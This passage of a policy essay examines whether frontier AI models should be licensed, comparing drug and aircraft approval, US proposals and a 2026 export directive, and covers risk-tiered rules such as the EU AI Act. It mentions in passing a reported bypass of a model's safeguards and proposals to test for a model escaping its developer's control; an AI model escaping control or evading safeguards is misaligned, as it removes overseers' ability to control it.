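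Notification requires a company to tell the agency about a particular product and sometimes to wait before proceeding. For example, before American drug companies first test a drug on people, they send their plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

Testing can be voluntary, and even when it is compulsory, the company may still decide whether to release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which developers would submit every frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.

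A power to block releases comes closest to a licence, but the agency has to take the initiative to use it. If the agency does nothing, perhaps because it has too few staff, the model goes on sale, whereas under a licence it would stay off the market. The agency's delays therefore hold up developers under a licence and expose the public to risk under a blocking power.

### How drugs and aircraft get approval

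A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it on a small group of people to find a tolerable dose, then on a larger group of patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. It sends the results to the FDA, whose scientists reanalyse the data. The law requires the company to show that the drug is safe for its intended use and to provide "substantial evidence" that it works. If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves the label, which states the drug's uses and dangers. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can require further studies or withdraw its approval.

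The later steps matter because trials before approval miss some harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that patients who took it for more than 18 months had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in stages. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate for its design and agrees with the FAA on which airworthiness rules apply. If the design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies, through calculations, ground tests and test flights. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate. Once the aircraft are flying, airlines and manufacturers report defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

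The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do checks on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of this arrangement. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that some employees representing the agency had not told it what they knew. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than regulators in many other countries.

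Most parts of these systems have some equivalent for frontier models, though usually the developer runs it.

| Part of a licence | New drug | New aircraft design | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prohibition | No sale without approval | No passenger flights without certificates | None in US statute |
| Standard | Safe and effective for a stated use | Airworthiness rules, plus special conditions for new features | Developers' own safety frameworks |
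| Evidence | Clinical trials | Calculations, ground tests, test flights | Tests for dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Decision-maker | FDA | FAA, with many checks by the manufacturer's staff | Usually the developer |
| Conditions | Labelling, prescription only | Operating limits, maintenance | Limits on who may use the model and for what |
| Monitoring | Side-effect reports, further trials | Defect reports, accident investigations | Records of use, incident reports |
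| Withdrawal | FDA withdraws approval | FAA grounds the fleet | Developer switches off a model it hosts, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded |

The safety standard is the hardest part of licensing to copy. Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate the chance of such a failure from the failure rates of components and how the components connect. Nobody can break a frontier model into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a drug, a frontier model also has no single stated use, so an agency cannot test it on a sample of the cases it will be used for.

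A hiring tool is easier to license in this respect because it has a single purpose. An agency could set an acceptable error rate and ask the vendor to show that the tool meets it on past job applications. But there are far more hiring tools than frontier models, so an agency that licensed them all would have many more license applications to review.

### Early proposals for AI licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why frontier models might need special rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent the misuse of a model they have released, and the capabilities spread quickly to others. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see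 what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. Options for enforcement included letting a supervisory authority punish developers who broke the standards, and requiring a license to release a model and potentially to develop one.

They also wanted developers who learned something significant after release to repeat the risk assessment. Vioxx is an example of why this is needed, and the need is greater for a model because users keep finding new ways to use it.

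That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that went further. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. This would have been more like licensing an airline than certifying an aircraft, because it focused on how the company worked. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, but an agency that knows the company well may learn of the danger sooner.

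CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly supported licences for powerful models that year. The federal government later came to oppose regulation that might slow development.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale started from a different problem, the difficulty people have in proving afterwards that a system wronged them when it made or shaped a decision about them. They proposed "unlawfulness by default", under which a developer would have to show, before using a high-risk system, that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes and legal basis were legitimate.

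For a hiring tool, this would reverse the position under New York's Local Law 144, which leaves employers to judge whether the law covers them. The vendor would have to defend its measure of fairness to an authority before the tool rejected anyone. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's standard, the authority would also consider whether anyone should use such a tool for hiring at all, which a purely technical test leaves out. But "unfair" and "legitimate" leave the authority a great deal of discretion, so this kind of licence would move the value judgement from the vendor to the authority rather than remove it.

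### What the US government did in June 2026

On May 4, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said he wanted frontier models to reach the public once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted by the blogger stephenvantran (2026). The next day Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the administration had no authority to require such vetting. Later that month the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order on the subject about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president and raised a fear within the industry that "voluntary" review could become de facto licensing.

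The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a revised order that President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified method of measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners. A previous draft had asked for 90 days of early access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

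Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order itself therefore created only voluntary testing. It prohibited nothing, set no standard for release and gave officials no power to refuse a release. But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, so it does not stop the government from using powers it has under other laws.

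The government did so ten days later. On June 12, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department can tell a single company that it needs an export licence for something the general rules do not list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, even one of its own employees in the United States. The company could not determine its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

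Amazon researchers prompted the directive by reporting a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the finding's importance. The company said that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could not check the government's case because, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government had not published the directive.

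On June 26 a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 restricted. The same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". GovConWire reports that Anthropic promised the government more access to models before release and fast warnings of significant ways around its safeguards. An agency could have made the same promises conditions of a licence.

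The directive's legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department relied on its authority over emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, considered it new to treat a model itself as a controlled technology, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual reason for concern. Between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had issued three opinions that companies took to mean remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not yet cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

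The directive did amount to permitting, at least for these two models. It prohibited foreign access by default, named a decision-maker and led to conditions and an approval. In practice it also worked as a withdrawal, because Fable 5 was already on sale. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, went further and described an emerging system of de facto licensing that was "voluntary" in name only. After Fable 5 disappeared overnight, companies had good reason to treat a request as an order. The limits on GPT-5.6 also support the think tank's view. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) later reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models both got the government's assent before wide release.

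Yet the system had no public standard for developers to build towards and no deadline for decisions, and a company that disagreed with a decision had little recourse apart from negotiation or a lawsuit.

### Proposals for a power in statute

Anthropic objected to the way the government had acted but still wanted it to have the power to block unsafe models, under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out such a process that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei had previously favoured laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and test results. He thought stricter laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have missed the main risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. By 2026 he believed models' hacking abilities had made this clear for cybersecurity, and that the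 form of biological risks might soon become clear too.

Amodei based his proposal on the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computation for its usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of human control, and for automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The proposal also included safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

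Amodei's plan would make testing compulsory and let the government block models, but it is only loosely comparable to aviation regulation. An aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that its aircraft is safe, whereas under Amodei's plan the government would have to find that a model was unacceptably risky.

US Senate negotiators considered a similar combination in September. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have a "duty of care" to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Rozen added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that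 the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

This account comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to a reporter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published a text and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

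TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic was offering to legislators and that Politico obtained in October. The government could block only a model that might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department but possibly paid by the developer, would report such a danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

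TechSpot joked that $999 million of damage would apparently be acceptable, but one could say the same of any numerical threshold. A more serious problem is that a threshold for the size of a harm is of little use without one for its probability, because almost any capable model might conceivably contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack.

The Senate draft lets the government act first and leaves the company to sue, while the Anthropic draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it acts. Anthropic's approach protects better against a repeat of June, but it is slower in an emergency and asks a judge with no technical training to decide a highly technical question. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of an earlier licensing bill, wanted specialists to decide on technical grounds and judges to step in only to keep the process fair, which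 is roughly how American courts treat the FDA.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced around the start of December 2026, is closer to a true licence because no advanced model could go on sale without approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as "a full-on licensing regime" that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

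### When a licence is worth its errors

Every licensing agency sometimes approves dangerous products and refuses safe ones. Whether licensing does more good than harm depends on how often the agency makes each mistake and how serious the consequences are.

Suppose that developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The agency's test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The agency blocks whatever the test flags. On average the results are:

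| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Passed | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

About 70% of the blocked models are safe, even though the test is right about most safe models and most dangerous ones. Safe models are so much more common that the small fraction the test wrongly blocks outnumbers the dangerous models it catches.

Let H be the harm that one dangerous model would do if released, after subtracting its benefits. Let B be the cost of wrongly blocking one safe model, and R the cost of one review. The agency prevents 4H of harm, blocks 9.5 safe models and pays for 100 reviews. Licensing is worthwhile if

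4H > 9.5B + 100R

or, dividing by four,

H > 2.375B + 25R

If a wrongful block costs $100 million and a review costs $2 million, both figures invented for the illustration, a dangerous model has to do more than $287.5 million of harm before licensing pays. For any other test, let p be the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models it catches and f the share of safe models it flags. The condition per model is then

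p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × B + R

Keeping the same costs and the same 5 dangerous models, the break-even point moves a long way with the quality of the test:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Harm per dangerous model at which licensing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | $287.5 million |
| 100% | 10% | $230 million |
| 80% | 5% | $169 million |
| 40% | 10% | $575 million |
| 100% | 100% | $1.94 billion |

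Halving the false alarms lowers the break-even point more than catching every dangerous model does. When the harms are very large, catching every dangerous model matters more. If each one would do $10 billion of harm, catching the fifth prevents another $10 billion of harm, while halving the false alarms saves only $475 million. An agency that licenses hiring tools should therefore worry a good deal about false alarms, while an agency that licenses models that might help someone start a pandemic should worry mostly about the dangerous models its tests miss.

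The bottom row describes a standard that no model can meet. Anthropic argued that the government applied such a standard in June. The company thinks no developer can yet make a model immune to every narrow trick for bypassing its safeguards, so recalling models over one such trick would halt almost all releases.

The example leaves out some effects that favour licensing. A developer whose model fails can often fix it and apply again, so a false alarm may cost a few weeks of sales instead of the whole value of the model. Developers who expect a test may also build safer models. However, customers may trust an approved model too much, which counts against licensing. If their carelessness doubled the harm from the one dangerous model that passed, the agency would prevent only 3H in total, and the break-even point would rise to about $383 million.

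### Weak tests and scarce experts

Nobody knows what the percentages in the example would be for frontier models. Measuring how many dangerous models a test catches requires a collection of models already known to be dangerous, and there are too few severe incidents to assemble one. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, government testers and outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards and found no method that worked broadly. Researchers elsewhere still found a narrow one. The two sides then disagreed about whether it mattered, and better testing alone would not have settled that disagreement.

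Supporters of licensing can reply that the FDA also approves drugs on incomplete evidence and compensates with conditions and monitoring. An AI agency could do the same by first permitting release to a small group, then widening access as experience accumulated. The June approvals roughly followed this pattern. The reply works best for dangers that appear gradually, such as side effects that show up in one patient after another. With an AI model, the first sign that the approval was a mistake might be a single use of it to make a biological weapon.

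The state also needs people who can run and interpret the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that compulsory testing with a deadline is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. Under a true licence, an unreviewed model stays off the market, so a staff shortage delays releases instead of letting untested models through. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, with much of that time spent on trials. Even a tenth of that time would be longer than the commercial life of many models.

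Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and frontier developers could certainly afford to do the same. Hiring reviewers is harder than funding them, since the people best able to test a frontier model can usually earn much more by building one. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration had already undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI by gutting agencies. An agency can borrow expertise from outside evaluators or from the companies themselves, but it then depends on people it is supposed to check.

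### Capture and favouritism

That dependence is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts toward the interests of the companies it regulates. An agency learns from the companies what is technically feasible and recruits from them, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The 737 MAX shows how capture can happen without bribery. Boeing's employees knew more about the aircraft than the FAA did, and the FAA relied on them to say what needed attention.

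Established companies may also welcome a licence because it keeps out competitors. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi quotes a critic who predicts that approval before release would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators' hands. The support of OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 makes the suspicion reasonable, though a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public.

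A law can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duties to register and undergo an annual audit would apply only to companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A company of that size can pay for a $2 million review. Exemptions do less to keep the standard itself from favoring large developers. If the agency adopts the tests that the largest developers already use, a rival with a different and perhaps safer design may have to pass tests that do not suit it. Public records of meetings, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and tests designed by people with no stake in the result would all help, but even after decades, aviation has not fully solved this problem.

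A separate danger is political favouritism, in which the government bends the process for its own ends. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that are out of favour, and that the risk is greater for a product that produces speech. The James Madison Institute, which also opposes vetting before release, cites China, where it says regulators began with a light registration requirement and then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". American courts restrain officials far more than Chinese courts do, so the example is a poor guide to what would happen in the United States, but it does show that an agency can turn registration into licensing without a new law.

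The Center for American Progress shares Cato's fear of retaliation, but it wants Congress to take control of the process, while Cato opposes the approval power itself. The June directive supports the Center's position in one respect. Without a licensing statute, the government could still take a model off the market, and could do so in an unpublished letter, with no standard against which anyone could compare its treatment of other companies. No public evidence establishes that favouritism motivated the directive, but the secrecy makes it impossible to rule out.

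A statute could require published tests, written reasons, equal deadlines and a quick appeal, and limit refusals to a short list of dangers, as Amodei proposes. Cato's objection still has some force, because a permanent agency would handle every release, whereas officials improvising their powers have to find a legal pretext each time. The protection the statute gave would depend on how independent the officials and judges applying it were.

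### Models beyond the agency's reach

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled the computers that ran the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and run it privately. The agency cannot monitor or recall those copies, so for open-weight models it must rely almost entirely on its decision before release, when the evidence is weakest. It might reasonably demand more evidence for these models, but this would especially burden academics and small companies that depend on free models.

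A foreign developer may never apply for a license. An American law can forbid companies to sell an unlicensed foreign model in the United States or host it on their servers, which would stop most businesses from using it, but a criminal could still download the model from abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation at home and let Chinese rivals win foreign markets.

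In the error-cost example, if half the harm from a blocked model would happen anyway because attackers would use another one, the agency prevents the equivalent of 2H instead of 4H, and the break-even point doubles to $575 million. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it claimed that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If it was right, the June directive prevented very little harm.

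The argument is weaker for a model that is well ahead of its rivals. A licence can delay the spread of a dangerous ability for as long as the lead lasts, and software companies can use that time to fix flaws before attackers find them. The release of Mythos 5 to trusted partners that defend critical infrastructure followed this reasoning. Delay helps much less against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because a few months may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

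## Risk-calibrated regulation and what makes it light-touch

An agency that had to license every AI system would spend most of its time on systems like spam filters and film recommendations. Governments usually concentrate instead on the systems that look most dangerous. People tend to call this approach both "risk-based" and "light-touch", although the first term refers to where regulatory effort goes and the second to how much of it there is.

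EU law on medical devices is calibrated to risk, and it is strict for the most dangerous devices. A company that makes sticking plasters declares for itself that they meet the rules, but a company that makes replacement heart valves has to satisfy a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. The notified body examines the valve's design and clinical evidence before sale, audits the manufacturer every year and sometimes visits unannounced.

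New York City's hiring law is light-touch because it lets employers keep using a tool whatever the results of its audit. But the law isn't calibrated to risk, since every employer it covers has the same duties whether the software screens fifty applicants or five million.

### The Hampton Report

In 2004 Britain's finance minister asked the businessman Philip Hampton how to reduce the cost of inspections and paperwork without weakening protection. His report, *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton 2005), covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than 3 million inspections a year, many of them out of habit. The Gaming Board's policy was to inspect every casino 12 times a year. The Environment Agency inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year. Local trading standards officers, who check things like shops' weights, visited only 60% of high-risk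 premises in 2002–03 but inspected low-risk ones more than 71,000 times.

Hampton wanted regulators to have a reason for every inspection. They should score businesses, "preferably mathematically", on their past conduct and the harm they might cause, and open the method to scrutiny so that businesses could see how to reduce their inspections. They should also carry out a few random inspections, to check the scores and to remind businesses with low risk scores that an inspector might still visit. After the Environment Agency began scoring waste sites, its inspections of them fell from 125,000 a year to 84,000.

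One of Hampton's examples shows how easily a plan to redirect inspections can become a plan to reduce them. In 2002–03 officers tested 22% of alcohol measures and found 2% of those inaccurate, while they tested 10% of traders' weights and found 6% of those inaccurate. Hampton suggested testing 5% of the alcohol measures and 20% of the weights, a ratio closer to that of the error rates. The table estimates the effect of this change, assuming that untested equipment is inaccurate as often as tested equipment. The bottom row shows what would happen if officers made as many inspections as before but tested every weight first.

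| | Inspections | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| What officers did | 389,000 | 8,500 |
| Hampton's suggestion | 121,000 | 3,900 |
| Same effort, all weights first | 389,000 | 15,200 |

Under Hampton's suggestion, inspectors would find more errors per inspection but fewer than half as many in total as before. If they redirected their inspections without reducing the number, they would find nearly twice as many as before. Hampton had a reason for cutting inspections, since most alcohol measures are designed to fail in the customer's favour. But that reason depends on a judgement that the missed errors hardly matter, which cannot be inferred from the error rates alone.

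Hampton's proposals were in large part meant to cut inspections. He estimated that they could remove up to a third, about a million a year, and the National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008) called his report "an ambitious programme to reduce the burdens on business". "Light-touch" describes only part of it, because Hampton also wanted regulators to spend the time they saved on advice, and he wanted tougher penalties for persistent offenders. He cited a man who was paid £60,000 to dump toxic waste and fined £30,000.

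Hampton also tried to keep politics out of the exercise. He distinguished the cost of meeting a standard, which he left to elected governments, from the cost of checking that businesses meet it, which everyone should want to minimise. An environmentalist and a factory owner might disagree about chimney filters, he wrote, but neither gains from needless paperwork. The distinction is useful, but it weakens once inspections become rare, because a careless owner can ignore the legislature's standard if nobody checks the filters.

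### From a list of risks to a list of inspections

Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, legal scholars who have studied many risk-based regulators, broke the method into five tasks, which *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) summarises. The regulator decides who or what is at risk, decides how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risks, sorts them into categories and allocates its resources by category.

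Suppose a regulator oversees two vendors of hiring software. It wants to protect qualified applicants from being wrongly rejected, and it will tolerate up to 1,000 wrongful rejections a year from any one vendor. Vendor A screens 100,000 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 2,000 people. Vendor B screens 5,000 and wrongly rejects 8%, or 400 people. Only A exceeds the limit, although its error rate is lower. The regulator therefore puts A in the high-risk category and inspects it every year, but visits B only occasionally and at random.

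Now suppose that A's customers are hiring for single shifts and B's for permanent jobs, and that the regulator counts the loss of a permanent job as ten times worse than the loss of a shift. B's score rises to 4,000, making B the priority. The order of inspection therefore depends on the weight of ten, which the regulator cannot measure through inspection.

Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, found that practical pressures also affect how agencies categorize risks, so a high score may reflect the agency's circumstances as well as the danger to the public. They worked with environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland, and concluded that in such agencies "low risk" means "low priority". An agency may label only as many risks "high" as its staff can handle. Its departments may exaggerate their own risks to win a bigger share of the budget. Where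 companies in higher categories pay higher fees, an agency short of money has a reason to move companies up.

### The AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act goes through the same steps, but legislators did most of the scoring, for whole categories of use. Hampton would have regulators score each business and revise the score as its conduct improved or worsened. The Act puts a hiring tool in the same tier whether its vendor is careful or careless.

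The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk that AI systems can pose to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The law bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements before sale, including risk management, good training data, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must mainly tell users that they are dealing with AI. The law sets no rules for minimal-risk systems.

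A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. A developer can claim that a system on this list poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must then record its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. Tools that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, so most software that ranks applicants remains high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, which would have left regulators without a list of the developers that had claimed the exemption. The legislators kept the duty in a simpler form, as the law firm Cooley reports.

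A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before sale, but its maker often carries this out. Among the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently involve outside assessors, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this July. Even a biometric developer may assess its own system if it follows official European standards in full. For AI in a regulated product, the assessment follows the law for that product. A notified body that checks a medical device will also check its AI, but adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

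The amendments also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. These are the dates now in force:

| Example | Treatment | Who checks before release | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | – | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose model above the computation threshold | Extra safety duties | The developer | August 2, 2025 |
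| New customer-service chatbot | Disclosure to users | Nobody | August 2, 2026 |
| App that makes fake nude images of real people | Banned without their consent | – | December 2, 2026 |
| Hiring tool | High-risk | The maker | December 2, 2027 |
| Facial recognition, where lawful | High-risk | A notified body, or the maker if it follows the standards in full | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs an outside check | High-risk | The device's notified body | August 2, 2028 |

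Legislators originally set August 2, 2026 for hiring tools and August 2, 2027 for AI in products, but moved the dates partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of the update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

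The delay will last longer for older systems. A vendor that puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2, 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. If the tool is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design stays the same. A tool's danger has little to do with when it was first sold, so this exception means that tools in the same risk tier can face different rules. It also gives vendors a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor.

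Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are far too demanding, and that the amendments were largely cosmetic and merely bought time. Kaminski described the risk regulation that lawmakers were then adopting for AI as "lighter-touch". The two views are compatible because they concern different things. A small hiring-software company will find the Act heavy because it must produce a great deal of documentation, while a rejected applicant may find it light because nobody outside the company has to read that documentation before the tool goes on sale.

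### The computation threshold

General-purpose models have no single use to classify, so the Act sorts them instead by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can use a voluntary EU Code of Practice to show compliance.

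A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

and falls below the threshold. With twice as many parameters and the same data it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls above it.

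The compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test its capabilities until later. The threshold also spares small companies, few of which can afford that much computation. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, and the threshold doesn't estimate how likely or how severe a harm would be.

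Both substitutions get worse with time. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models rise above it. The Act allows for some of this. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, and the Commission can add a model from below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Used this way, the threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, though it would be a poor way to decide which models are safe.

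### Ten large risks and a thousand small ones

Suppose a country has ten high-risk systems, each with an expected loss of €3 million a year, and a thousand low-risk systems, each with an expected loss of €50,000.

| | Systems | Expected loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Low-risk | 1,000 | €0.05 million | €50 million |

A regulator that looked only at the top tier and did its job perfectly would still leave €50 million of the €80 million untouched.

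Inspectors would still prevent more loss per visit in the top tier. If an inspection halves a system's expected loss, ten inspections in the top tier save €15 million, and it would take 600 in the bottom tier to save as much. The regulator needs something cheaper than inspection for the small risks. For example, if most of the low-risk systems share a fault, one rule requiring suppliers to fix it might cut the bottom tier's losses by 40%, saving €20 million, which is more than the ten inspections would save.

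Black and Baldwin describe the same problem on farms. The waste that one farmer washes out of a milking parlour does little damage, but a river may not be able to absorb the waste from thousands of farms. A regulator that scores each farm separately will see only trivial risks and miss the large one it would find by scoring the practice of washing out milking parlours as a whole.

AI systems can be worse than farms in this respect, because many of them may run on the same model. Suppose each of the thousand low-risk systems has a 1% chance each year of failing and doing €5 million of damage, which gives the €0.05 million in the table. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and the total damage seldom exceeds €100 million. If they all depend on one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of a €5 billion loss, and otherwise no loss. The expected loss is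 €50 million a year in both cases, so a score based on expected loss would be the same for both.

The AI Act partly addresses this by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which are the most likely common source of failure. It does less about small harms that build up across many unrelated systems, because it places almost no requirements on systems in the lowest-risk tier and so collects little information about them.

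### Deciding where the line falls

Negotiators settled some of the Act's boundaries by bargaining. In a note from April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, rejected a change that would have largely exempted medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. It offered the European Parliament a compromise package instead. Although the risks of AI in lifts and machinery had not changed, the final law removed only machinery from the list of products that the high-risk rules cover directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

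The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. This seems sensible, but a lot depends on how the developer describes the system. If the developer calls a feature a convenience, the feature starts outside the tier, and a regulator has to show that its failure would be dangerous.

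This doesn't make the lines arbitrary. Legislators had to draw them somewhere, and public negotiation is a fairly good way to do it. Problems arise when people later treat the tier as a finding about the technology. This is another example of Wagner's "science charade", and words like "minimal" encourage it.

### Risks that change after classification

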